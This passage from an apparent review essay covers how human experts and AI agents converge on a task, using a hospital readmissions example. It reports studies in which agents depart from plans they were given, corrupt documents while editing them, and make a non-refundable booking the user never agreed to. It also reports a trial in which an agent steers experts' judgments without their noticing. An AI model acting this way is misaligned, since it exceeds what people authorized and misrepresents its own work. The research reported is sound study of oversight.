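The first term is the expected success at the task over time, and γ gives later results less weight. d_W is the difference between the expert's and the agent's beliefs about causes, d_G is the difference between their goals, and the two λs set how much each difference counts.

Taken literally, the formula rewards an agent for agreeing with an expert who is wrong. Jain and Khurana recognize this danger and say the agent should challenge the expert when the evidence contradicts the expert's view, but the formula doesn't yet include that. The formula also depends on beliefs that nobody can observe directly, so they suggest comparing the diagrams that the two sides draw, or testing whether each can predict the other's answers to what-if questions. This is a research agenda, with no working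 system or experiment behind it so far. Its main contribution here is to point out that two parties can agree on every rule for counting readmissions and still disagree about why patients come back.

### Unread plans and plans the agent doesn't follow

People often don't take the time to read these displays. Six of the 10 practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited how long they spent on them or simply approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result or could undo it later. One said reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes.

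The rule for deciding when to ask a question can be adapted to this. Let p be the chance that the plan contains a serious error, s the chance that the expert spots it, f the chance that the agent then follows the corrected plan, C the cost of the error and r the time spent reading. Reading is worthwhile when:

**p × s × f × C > r**

Suppose that p is 0.3, f is 0.9 and an error would waste 60 minutes of the epidemiologist's time. Five minutes of careful reading that would catch the error half the time saves an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 60 = 8.1 minutes, so it is worth doing. A one-minute skim that would catch it one time in 20 saves only 0.8 minutes, so skipping it would be slightly better. Skimming may be even worse than this, because Felder and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewing a plausible plan increased people's misplaced trust.

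The factor f is there because an agent may not follow an accepted plan. Many participants in the *Magentic-UI* study thought the agent followed its plans faithfully. But one of the practitioners had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the code. Felder and colleagues also cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, which found that the agents often departed from the plans they had been given. Good plans improved the results, but poor plans led to worse results than having no plan.

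This risk depends on what turns the plan into a result. In the what-if study, a fixed program built each chart from the specification, so if a field read "discharge", the chart could not count from admission unless the program had a bug. Pista displays the actual formula in the cells. A plan in ordinary language is not guaranteed to match the result, because a language model has to interpret it again when it writes the code.

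WAYPOINT attaches checks to plans of that kind, each with an expected result, which the agent has to run, and it records what happened. The epidemiologist could add one check to the readmissions plan that patient A is on the March list and another that patient B is not. The agent's original rule fails both. The epidemiologist can write these checks without knowing any code, and they test the list the agent produces, whatever its plan says about the clock.

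## Correcting the agent's work and making the correction last

The epidemiologist's two checks show that the agent's list is wrong, but they don't repair the rule behind it. Suppose the epidemiologist sees patient B on the March list and tells the agent that someone who came back for scheduled chemotherapy doesn't belong there. That remark has to get through six stages before it improves the April chart, and it can fail at any of them:

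| Stage | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The expert notices the error | The epidemiologist looks only at the total, which is 2, as expected |
| 2. The expert says what is wrong | They write only "this doesn't look right" |
| 3. The agent interprets the correction | It thinks the remark is about patient B alone and not about planned returns |
| 4. The agent changes the work | It apologizes and runs the same query again |
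| 5. The agent keeps the rest intact | While rewriting the query, it starts to count patient C's transfer |
| 6. The agent applies the lesson to the next case | In April a new session begins, and the chemotherapy patients are back on the list |

The first five stages can give the epidemiologist a correct chart for March, but only the last brings convergence.

### Why people give so little feedback

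Most people don't tell a chatbot much about what it got wrong. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which roughly 4% contained any feedback, some of it as short as "wrong". To find out why, they interviewed 11 people who regularly used chatbots for complex work and five who had little such experience. They describe four barriers, each with a part played by the model and a part played by the person:

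- **Common ground.** The model loses track of the goal. The person gives up or starts a new chat, which throws away everything the two had established.
- **Verifiability.** The model makes things up. The person gets tired of checking and accepts the result after a quick look.
- **Communication.** The model doesn't ask what an unclear remark means. The person knows something is wrong but can't put it into words.
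- **Informativeness.** The model does too little, or changes things nobody asked it to change. The person just repeats the request.

The person's failures and the agent's make each other more likely. One participant said they probably wouldn't try a certain task again after learning that it takes seven prompts. Several of the inexperienced participants hadn't known they could give feedback. Almost all the comments people described were about the current output rather than how the model should work in future. In the readmissions case, "take patient B out" is a comment on the current output, while "planned returns never count" would also help in April.

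Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat program with tools to address these barriers. Users could comment on a highlighted passage, undo a step, compare two versions side by side, or ask how the model had interpreted their feedback. They could also open a panel where the model asked questions until a vague complaint became specific. Twenty people each wrote one text with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT.

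| | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that was specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that was clearly worded (difference not significant) | 78% | 85% |
| Characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 |
| Participants' rating of the output (out of 5) | 3.87 | 3.91 |

The tools improved what people told the model, but participants thought their texts were about equally good with and without them. Nine of the 20 still felt that the burden was on them to give the right feedback. The increase in message length is hard to interpret because FeedbackGPT added the highlighted passages to the user's message, so some of the extra characters may be quotation. The study mainly concerns the second stage of a correction, and better feedback won't improve the result much if the model mishandles it.

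*Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people should be able to mark which part of the model's reasoning is at fault, such as an assumption, a piece of evidence or an inference. The epidemiologist might tell the agent that its concept of a readmission is too broad. That correction also applies to patients who aren't on the March list, but the epidemiologist can make it only if the agent shows which concept it used. The paper reports no experiment testing the proposal, which also requires more of people who already struggle to explain what is wrong.

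### Editing the answer instead of describing the change

An expert who can't describe a correction may still be able to make it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, list three things that go wrong when a person sends a correction as a message. The model may spoil something that was right, repeat its mistake, or make the change and then reason badly from it. They suspect that old mistakes in the conversation are partly to blame, since the model reads them again each time it answers. Their alternative works like this:

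1. The expert edits the wrong passage in the model's answer.
2. The expert deletes whatever depended on that passage.
3. The model continues from the corrected text, without the old version in front of it.

They tested this on math, science, coding and logic problems with five open models of up to 70 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini stood in for the expert. It had the right answer to most problems, and it pointed out the earliest serious error and suggested a fix without giving the answer away. It also made the edits. The table shows the percentage of problems that two of the smaller models had solved by the last round. The fourth column combines the two methods by giving the model the edited answer as a new message and keeping the whole conversation.

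| Problems and model | First answer | Correction as a message | Edited answer as a message | Edit in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| Math, Gemma-3-4B | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| Science, Gemma-3-4B | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

On the science problems, most of the improvement came from putting the correction into the answer. On the math problems, this helped Qwen only once the old conversation was also removed. Both parts of the method seem to matter, to degrees that depend on the task.

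The logic puzzles give more detail, because Choi and colleagues could check every cell of the grid after every round. When the models received corrections as messages, they kept over 90% of the cells they already had right. But they applied fewer of the corrections as the conversation went on, and eventually fixed fewer than 10% of the errors that the feedback hadn't mentioned. A long conversation seems to lead a model to keep its earlier work, including the parts it should change.

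Only 40.6% of a sample of GPT-5-mini's edits to math answers were appropriate, so a careful person might get more out of the method. But the model had access to the right answer, which a real expert may not have.

Choi and colleagues also ran sessions of up to 90 minutes with 15 people who had each written at least one paper in English. A model summarized papers the participants already knew, and they improved the summaries by messaging the model, by editing the text themselves, and with a free choice between the two. They rated editing above messaging on all five questions, and the ratings differed most on how tired they felt. The model rewrote the whole summary after each message, so participants had to reread all of it, and sometimes an earlier fix had disappeared.

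Participants rated the free choice highest. They described reorganizing a summary by message and then polishing it by hand. Editing was little help when they didn't know how to fix a passage themselves. The ratings cover only one kind of task and don't show whether the summaries became more accurate.

If the epidemiologist deletes patient B from the March list, they fix only that list. They can fix every month by instead changing "Included" to "Excluded" next to "Planned returns" in the specification, provided a fixed program produces the chart from the specification. An agent's mistakes can also be harder to undo than errors in a text. If the agent has already emailed the wrong chart to the hospital's board, deleting the text that followed the error won't unsend the email.

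### What else changes during a correction

An agent can make the right change and also damage something nearby. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from crystallography to music notation. The best models tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions. The damage came from occasional severe errors rather than building up evenly, and these errors are easy to miss because most of the document is fine. Newer models may do better.

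Even a narrow instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will change only what it was asked to. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that models changed the meaning of human essays even when they were given expert feedback and asked to correct only the grammar.

After asking the agent to leave out planned returns, the epidemiologist will naturally look for chemotherapy patients in the new list. They have less reason to recheck patient C, whom the agent had handled correctly. It would therefore help to keep a few known cases (A and D count; B and C don't) and test the agent on them after every correction, even one that seems unrelated to transfers.

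### Twelve rounds of "improve it"

People who can't say what is wrong sometimes just ask for a better version. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, automated this process without an expert guiding it. They ran 12 rounds per task, on 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, code and math. In some runs the model got a vague instruction each round, such as to improve the answer. In others it got a more specific one, such as to make the code faster or explain each step of a proof in more detail.

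They describe a pattern of converging, drifting and collapsing. The model settles on a solution early, moves away from the original intent, and ends up stuck with something stable but unproductive:

- **Code.** The stronger models did best on their first attempt (Claude Sonnet 4 passed 90% of the tasks in one condition), and their pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth round. Under vague instructions, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length.
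- **Ideas.** Llama-3.1-8B's last answers contained almost no new phrases, although they had become far longer.
- **Math.** Models tended to stick with one line of reasoning and defend it even when it was wrong.

The math results don't fit the pattern very well, though. Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% over the 12 rounds, and it reached 76% with the instruction to elaborate on each step. That instruction contained no information about the error, so the model probably benefited from doing more work on problems it could solve.

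The setup also exaggerates the danger. After the first round, the prompt contained only the model's last answer and the instruction, not the original task. Some of the collapse in code may have happened because the prompt no longer included the code's purpose. A real agent can usually reread the request. The models are also old, and one was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The experiment suggests that repeating a vague request helps only when the model can find the answer by itself. *SYNACT* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) distinguishes slips, which another attempt can repair, from knowledge gaps, which it can't. If the hospital's files don't explain why the epidemiologist wants the count, the choice about planned returns is a knowledge gap, and the agent couldn't close it even by redoing the chart 12 times.

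### From a correction to a stored note

Even when the March chart is right, the correction is lost at the end of the session unless something stores it, because talking to a language model doesn't normally change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The agent can keep a note and read it next time, someone can turn several corrections into a general rule, or developers can change the weights by training the model further.

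Notes are the simplest option, but the agent has to decide which corrections to write down. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that picks out corrections from ordinary conversation. It discards those that concern only the current task, keeps lasting ones, and stores those that apply only in certain situations together with the conditions. If the epidemiologist says to leave patient D out this month because the hospital is still reviewing the record, the agent should forget that instruction by May. It should remember the remark about planned returns, along with the purpose of the count.

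Agents can also store things the expert never agreed to. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant made a suggestion, the user changed the subject to ask when their passport expired, and the memory system recorded the suggestion as the user's preference. In another, the assistant had suggested booking campsites automatically, and the user never accepted. When a later request involved a $95 non-refundable deposit and the memory contained only that suggestion, all three agents made the booking.

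In the Tangram experiment, matchers could accept a description just by continuing with the same task. When someone asks about a passport instead, the question isn't evidence that they agree about anything else.

Telling an agent that a note is wrong isn't enough to get rid of it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examined personal agents that had saved users' claims and let them affect later answers. One of them, Hermes-Agent, failed on 36.3% of follow-up requests in the same field. When the user spent two turns taking the claim back in conversation, the failure rate fell only to 33.6%. When the user spent those turns correcting the stored notes instead, it fell to 30.3%, but about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. An expert who wants to be sure that a note is gone can open the file to check.

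A good note doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it either. *TellOnce* (2026), which turns users' corrections into rules for later tasks, starts from the observation that an agent may remember a correction and not act on it. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents that had repaired their own mistakes without an expert met the same tasks again three times. They avoided 18.9% of 185 earlier mistakes on all three occasions, compared with 9.7% without the lessons. Even with the lessons, most of the mistakes came back at least once.

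### Notes that cover too much

If the agent writes "leave out patient B", the note is useless in April. The broader note "leave out planned returns" may lead the agent to wrongly exclude those patients when a colleague asks for a forecast of bed demand.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) separates two ways in which this happens, using three sets of situations:

- **sc(H)** contains the situations in which the original exchange justifies the lesson. Here these are the counts meant to show whether the hospital sends people home too early.
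- **sc(m)** contains the situations that the note claims to cover.
- **sc_π(m)** contains the situations in which the agent acts on the note.

An agent overgeneralizes at write time if sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H), because the note is too broad. It overgeneralizes at read time if the note has the right limits and the agent ignores them. Suppose the hospital gives the agent ten tasks, seven of them counts of early discharges and three of them bed forecasts:

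| Note | Agent respects the note's limits | Agent ignores the note's limits |
|---|---|---|
| "For early-discharge counts, leave out planned returns" | 0 tasks wrong | 3 tasks wrong |
| "Leave out planned returns" | 3 tasks wrong | 3 tasks wrong |

The expert can prevent the error at the bottom left by reading the note and adding the missing condition, but nothing the expert writes will fix the error at the top right.

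Storing the case with the rule makes the rule's limits clearer. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) gives the example of a database query for people aged at least 18 that wrongly leaves out those exactly 18. The system tests the fix and saves it with the result and the condition that the boundary value belongs in the answer. A later query for people strictly above 18 should keep the original comparison. But an automatic checker decides whether the fix worked, and the epidemiologist's task has no such checker unless they supply the known cases.

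### Rules that wait for a mistake

The SynAct method is meant to derive general rules from a small amount of expert time. The "expert" in its experiments was Claude Opus, so the results show how a less capable model can use a stronger one's corrections, but not whether a person would write equally good rules.

The method begins by finding the decisions most worth an expert's attention. The agent does the same task several times, and the system looks for choices that lead to different results. It measures this as mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the outcome O minus the uncertainty that remains once the action A is known:

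**I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)**

Suppose the agent counts March's readmissions eight times, always including planned returns. In four runs it starts the clock at admission and lists patients B and D. In the other four it starts the clock at discharge and lists A, B and D. If we don't know which clock a run used, the two lists are equally likely, so H(O) is 1 bit. The clock determines the list, so H(O | A) is 0 and the choice of clock scores 1 bit. If half the runs using each clock also drew a blue line and half a gray one, the color would score 0 because it has no effect on the list.

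So the system would ask about the clock but not the color. It would never ask about planned returns, because all eight runs treated them the same way. Liu, Li and Klinkner acknowledge that when an agent is consistently wrong, the consistency can hide the error.

The expert then writes a short rule and a description of the mistake it prevents. The agent first tries each new task without the rule. If the attempt fails and shows that kind of mistake, the agent tries again with the rule. Across four benchmarks and four small or mid-sized models, one round of this process raised accuracy by an average of 8.3 percentage points.

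Waiting for a mistake before applying the rule mattered. With another method, which always showed the agent its stored lessons, one small model's accuracy on database questions fell from 47.6% to 30.0%. When SynAct's own rule was always on, 32 to 36 answers that had been right became wrong. None did when the rule was held back, but the design guarantees that, since the agent stops as soon as the benchmark marks its first attempt correct. The epidemiologist's chart isn't marked automatically, so a real agent would have to judge whether its first attempt had failed.

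### Twenty tasks with the same person

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's corrections carry over to new work. Fifteen computer science PhD students worked with an agent on research paper abstracts, and 15 people with data analysis experience worked with one on charts. In each group, five people had an agent that kept notes, five had one whose weights changed, and five had one that learned nothing. Everyone did 20 tasks.

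People could change the agent's plan, edit its output, send messages, or revise a list of criteria the output had to meet. After each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the note-keeping agent an updated file of facts and preferences and a set of step-by-step procedures. The other kind of adaptation trained the model to prefer the finished version to its own first draft, so that it would start with something like the finished version next time.

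The main measure was the quality of the agent's first draft, before the person had commented on that task. A language model scored it against the criteria that the person had arrived at by the end. The figures are the average percentage of criteria met:

| Adaptation and task | Draft without adaptation | Draft with adaptation | After the person's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, abstracts | 81.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 |
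| Notes, charts | 77.0 | 86.9 | 95.0 |
| Weights, abstracts | 82.8 | 86.5 | 91.1 |
| Weights, charts | 69.0 | 81.1 | 93.8 |

In every row, adaptation closed about half the gap between an ordinary first draft and the corrected version. (Wang and colleagues give the largest relative gain as 20.9%, but their scores for it, 69.0 and 81.1, work out to 17.5%.) The adapted agents also did 2.2 to 5.0 percentage points better on 30 further tasks without human involvement. This is fairly direct evidence of convergence, since the drafts had fewer errors on new cases. Different people worked with the two kinds of agent, so we can't tell from the table which kind learns better.

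The scores are averages over all 20 tasks, including the earliest, when the agent had learned little or nothing, so they don't show how the gain grew from one task to the next. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) tracked agents over 20 sessions. Those with a memory needed fewer and fewer turns to satisfy the user, compared with those without one.

The agent learned more from people's actions than from their messages. Wang and colleagues took the sessions in which the agent had learned nothing and used them to adapt an agent afterward. Using messages alone raised the score for charts from 66.4 to 68.0, while including all the edits and other actions raised it to 75.6. For abstracts, the score rose from 80.8 to 81.9 with messages alone and to 84.9 with the actions included. This fits the finding that people can often fix a passage more easily than they can explain what is wrong with it.

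On abstracts, the agents also learned over 70% of what people taught them about terminology and surface form, such as word limits, but only 42% to 43% of what people taught them about framing the problem and being specific where the context called for it. The epidemiologist's agent would probably learn the preferred date format before it learned when to count a transfer as a new stay.

The agents with changed weights had less to read before each task than those with notes, using 63% less input for abstracts and 88% less for charts. But the epidemiologist can open a file of notes, find "leave out planned returns" and add the missing condition, which they can't do with weights.

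A lesson in either form can also make an agent overconfident. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), agents that learned only by asking before they acted stopped asking once they were confident about the user's preferences, and rarely started again when those preferences changed. Agents that also received corrections after acting recovered quickly.

### When two experts teach the same agent

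An agent that several people correct will eventually get contradictory corrections. Wang and colleagues compared the criteria of different people on the same task and counted a criterion as shared if more than 60% of the others also had it. About 70% were shared, and the rest were personal. Some of the personal criteria were incompatible. For example, one person liked numbered points in an abstract and another avoided them.

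They then tried to combine what the separate agents had learned into a single agent. For charts, every method helped, by 1.1% to 3.3%. For abstracts, merging everyone's notes lowered the score by 2.7%, and training one model on everyone's sessions lowered it by 2.3%. Only averaging the separately trained weights helped, by 1.0%. The merged notes did worst on the shared criteria, which one would expect to be easiest to combine.

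*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) points out that contradictory notes can also make an agent switch back and forth between them. It proposes that a memory system should check each new lesson against the old ones, then add it, merge it, use it to replace an old one, or reject it. The system should also record where each lesson came from, so that people can trace a result back to whoever taught the agent to produce it.

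In the hospital, such a record would show that the epidemiologist asked the agent to leave out planned returns and that the manager who forecasts beds asked it to include them. These instructions are compatible as long as the notes say what each count is for. But if a second epidemiologist wants planned returns included in the early-discharge count, no added condition will reconcile the two epidemiologists' rules. The agent should then show them both the disagreement and let them settle it. If it follows the latest correction instead, the chart will change whenever a different person uses it.

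## When the expert's own idea of the task changes

The chart can also change because the epidemiologist changes their mind. An agent that relies on questions, plans and stored notes treats the expert's task model as a fixed target. Liu and colleagues' notation has one set of true requirements for a whole project, and the robot in an assistance game tries to learn preferences that stay the same. But after three months of looking at lists of patients, an epidemiologist may want a different count from the one they had in mind in March, and an agent that has learned the March rule will then be using an outdated one.

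### Intentions that form during the work

*How Systems Treat Intent* summarizes the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's argument that people use a plan as a resource and depart from it as circumstances unfold, so the plan doesn't determine what they do. The review also draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that intentions are partial, meaning that someone can commit to an end and fill in the details while acting. For example, an epidemiologist can be committed to finding out whether the hospital sends people home too early and have no view on transfers until she comes across one.

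Bratman also separated intentions from desires. A desire is one consideration among several, while an intention settles what a person will do and resists reconsideration. People often express both in the same words. "Leave out planned returns" could be a firm rule, or just a way for the epidemiologist to see how the chart looks without them. Almost none of the systems in the review's 198 papers make this distinction. The review covers open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, and leaves out tools that only support analysis. It suggests that an agent could show a preview when a person is trying out an idea, and carry it out in full only once they have committed to it.

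In *DuetUI*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people aged 20 to 27 to design their ideal interface for planning a trip, then another for moving to a new city. Participants had a chatbot, a notepad, a drawing canvas and a tool that turned descriptions into working mock-ups. All 12 stated their goals in phases, starting with something basic and deciding what to change once they had a result. One said, "after I see something, I might have different ideas."

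This shows that people state their goals gradually, but it is less clear how often the goals themselves changed. One participant expected a bookmark feature to include deletion, reasoning that "if you can add, you must also be able to remove". That participant probably had the requirement all along and hadn't mentioned it. The tools also made mock-ups easy to get and revise, so people had little reason to plan everything first. Xu and colleagues later built a system in which a user's changes to an interface guide the agent's next step. It made 24 people more efficient than a baseline did, but that doesn't show whether their goals changed either.

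### Standards that shift during grading

Better evidence comes from people who had to put their standards into words. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) studied nine practitioners who had built software with language models as they used EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks on a model's output. In the task provided, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria and graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen looked for checks that agreed with their grades.

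Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones to fit what the model did. For example, two participants at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

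Grades can also hide a change of mind. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they no longer thought was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. An agent learning from those grades would learn a standard the person had already abandoned.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because criteria depend on the outputs, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. That is plausible, but the study couldn't test it because participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool.

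*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) looked at criteria that domain experts and lay users wrote, including some they wrote while reviewing outputs. Its findings broadly agree with the earlier study, but some topics came up less often during the review, perhaps because concrete examples narrowed people's attention. Language models also tended to base criteria on the output they were given. The paper therefore raises the question of how much of the change in criteria is real drift and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. An epidemiologist who works out their rules from March's list may likewise forget about any kind of patient who didn't come back in March.

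### Learning, settling and fixating

An expert's idea of a task can change for different reasons that look alike from the outside. Suppose the epidemiologist starts out wanting to count returns to either of the two hospitals, but by June counts only returns to their own. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Learning.** They found out that the sister hospital records outpatient infusions as admissions, so most of the "returns" there aren't readmissions.
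- **Settling.** The agent couldn't reliably match patients across the two hospitals, so they made do with one. This is a sensible compromise until they forget that it was one.
- **Fixating.** The agent's first chart happened to cover one hospital. They spent weeks improving it and never went back to the question of which hospitals to include.

In each case the epidemiologist stops correcting the agent, and the two task models converge. But the count improves only if the epidemiologist has learned something. People may also pick up an agent's way of describing a task for no particular reason, as some did with an agent's labels in a joint puzzle.

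Criteria drift could include any of these. Adding a criterion after seeing a new kind of error looks like learning. Changing "all" to "most" looks like settling, but the participants may have realized that their original rule was too strict. We can't tell from the grades which happened.

### How far an agent can move an expert

A randomized trial shows how much an expert's choices can depend on the agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, who work out causes from data. The agent was Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Participants analyzed data from an imaginary farm cooperative and recommended either extending an advisory service to all its farms or ending it. They made four analytical decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible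 answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent favored, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants didn't know about the coin flip.

Participants went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent argued against them than if it agreed. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and may be due to chance (p = 0.069).

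The coin flip makes it hard to explain these results as learning, because a coin can't affect which answer the facts support. Participants may have picked up a sound argument, but with the opposite flip they would have heard a sound argument for the other answer. Still, both answers were defensible, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. The agent also seems to have improved the analyses. According to IT之家's news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 6% of analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it.

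Asking experts why they chose something does not reliably reveal this influence. When participants justified their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. *How Systems Treat Intent* calls an intention "induced" when the system suggests it and the user comes to believe it was their own idea. Few of the systems in its review record who contributed what.

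People had trouble recognizing such influences before language models, too. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the prices on property listings. The prices influenced professional real estate agents' valuations as much as students'. The students admitted this, but the professionals mostly denied it.

Confidence is also a poor sign of learning. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. With the AI available, people hardly ever declined to answer. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Because the advice was always wrong, the study doesn't show how AI usually affects accuracy. But it suggests that an epidemiologist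 with no view on transfers might adopt the agent's rule when they would otherwise have said they hadn't decided.

### Evidence of fixation in creative work

The trial tested an agent that argued for its choices, but just seeing a first draft might influence people even without an argument. Subramonyam and colleagues raised this possibility in their theory of envisioning. It seems most likely to matter in creative work, where people have no right answer to check their ideas against.

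*In Search of "Weird Corners"* (Williams, 2026) describes how nine professional creatives responded to an AI prototype designed to resolve ambiguity and settle on a direction. The prototype helped them get started, but it often smoothed away what was individual about their work, which Williams calls "aesthetic sanitization". They wanted a collaborator that would push back and suggest unexpected directions. This is evidence of what some professionals dislike, but nine people's reactions to one prototype can't show how often early drafts narrow people's ideas, or whether the same people would have explored more without AI.

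*Material for Thought* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) gives a reason to expect narrowing. It draws on Donald Schön, who described skilled work as a conversation with materials. An architect sketches a layout, notices something in it and revises it. On this view, a draft that changes the architect's mind has served its purpose. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that language models differ from paper or clay because they tend to agree with people and resolve tension too soon. They also cite Peter Dalsgaard's warning that polished AI output may lead designers to refine the surface and neglect how they have framed the problem.

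Their remedy is Loom, a writing tool in which language models play characters and the author can interrupt whenever a conflict resolves too easily, for example by having a letter fall out of someone's coat. The author can then compare how the story develops with different interruptions. They argue for Loom but report no user study of how it affects writers.

They also cite evidence against fixation. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that working with AI led to losses on tasks where people chose between options and gains on tasks where they created something. Only about 10% of the comparisons involved creation, and better results don't rule out fixation, because a writer could produce a better story after considering fewer possible ones. The evidence for fixation is therefore weak. A stronger test would randomly assign some people to sketch their own ideas before seeing a draft and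 then compare how many different directions each group tried.

### Telling the changes apart

The tests below are a suggestion and don't come from any of these studies, though one borrows the trial's use of random assignment. They require several experts with the same kind of task. Suppose again that some epidemiologists have come to count returns to only one hospital:

| Test | Learned | Settled | Fixated |
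|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly start experts with a draft covering one hospital or both | Same rule from either draft | Same rule from either draft | Rule depends on the draft |
| Tell them that the agent can now match patients across hospitals | Keep counting one | Go back to counting both | Could do either, since the news may remind them of the question |

A third test is to check whether the reason is true, for example by looking up 20 of the sister hospital's "returns" to see whether they were infusions. An expert who believes a false claim about the records would give the same results as one who has learned something true, as long as both would have heard the claim regardless of which draft they started with.

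A hospital with a single epidemiologist can't run the experiment with drafts, but the epidemiologist could write down their rule before seeing any output, then record the date and reason for each change. A note such as "one hospital only, because the agent can't match patients" would make the compromise easy to reverse. The record would be less reliable for changes that followed an argument from the agent, since the experts in the trial often gave the agent's reasons as their own.

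### Whether the agent should agree with the expert

There are good reasons to want an agent to agree with the expert. An epidemiologist who has decided that planned returns don't count shouldn't have to defend that decision every month. The purpose of the count is theirs to choose, and an agent that argues about everything may change their mind for no good reason, as the coin flips did.

An agent that adopts all of an expert's assumptions can't help the expert discover that one is wrong. Suppose a ward mistakenly starts marking emergency returns as planned. The epidemiologist trusts that field, and an agent that has learned to trust it too will leave those patients out of its count. The count falls, which pleases the epidemiologist, and neither checks why some of the "planned" patients arrived by ambulance.

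Agreement can also preserve a view that the expert would otherwise have outgrown. Michael Schrage argues, according to a summary by MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, that an agent perfectly aligned with what someone wanted yesterday can quietly keep them wanting the same thing. His argument is theoretical, but it fits the finding that agents that had become confident about a user's preferences rarely started asking again when those preferences changed.

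The expert may also mistake the agent's agreement for an independent second opinion. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines their own evidence with an AI's. The AI may have some of the same evidence as the person, and someone who ignores this overlap counts the shared evidence twice, an error called correlation neglect.

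For example, suppose the epidemiologist wants to know whether a patient went home too early and begins with even odds. The discharge notes favor "too early" by 3 to 1, and a conversation with the ward staff favors the opposite by 4 to 1. Together these give odds of 3 to 4, or a 43% chance that the patient left too early. The agent has read only the same notes, and it reports odds of 3 to 1. Its report contains no new evidence, so λ is 1 and the answer should still be 43%. If the epidemiologist treats the report as fresh evidence, the notes are counted twice and outweigh what the staff said, and the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%.

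In the model, giving such a person a more capable AI can make them less accurate when λ > 1 − β/2, where λ is the share of the AI's evidence that overlaps with theirs and β is how much weight they put on the AI's evidence. With full trust (β = 1), this can happen once more than half of the evidence overlaps. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who takes an AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which presents an earlier model, finds that people who ignore overlap still benefit from AI when the overlap is low.

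There is less evidence that people make this mistake with AI. Kong and colleagues assume they might, then fit their model to data from 643 people answering multiple-choice questions. The overlap in those data was too small to show clearly whether people ignored it. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, and the clearer problem was that people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. At that level of trust, the overlap would have to exceed about 86% before a better AI could do harm. An agent that has spent months learning from one expert's corrections might come closer to that much overlap than a chatbot answering a stranger's question, but none of these studies measured it.

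Agents don't automatically adopt a person's beliefs, either. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) had two coding agents repeat an analysis of whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Among human researchers, prior beliefs about this had been a major source of differences in results. Telling the agents to hold an anti-immigration belief did not detectably change their average estimates. But the agents were given this belief in a prompt, so the finding may not apply to an agent that has stored months of a person's corrections as notes.

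The agent should probably accept the expert's purpose and definitions but keep testing the expert's factual assumptions. For example, it can leave out planned returns as instructed and still check whether the "planned" field is accurate. When it disagrees about a judgment call, it can present the strongest arguments for both sides or ask for the expert's view before giving its own, as the researchers behind the trial recommend, according to IT之家.

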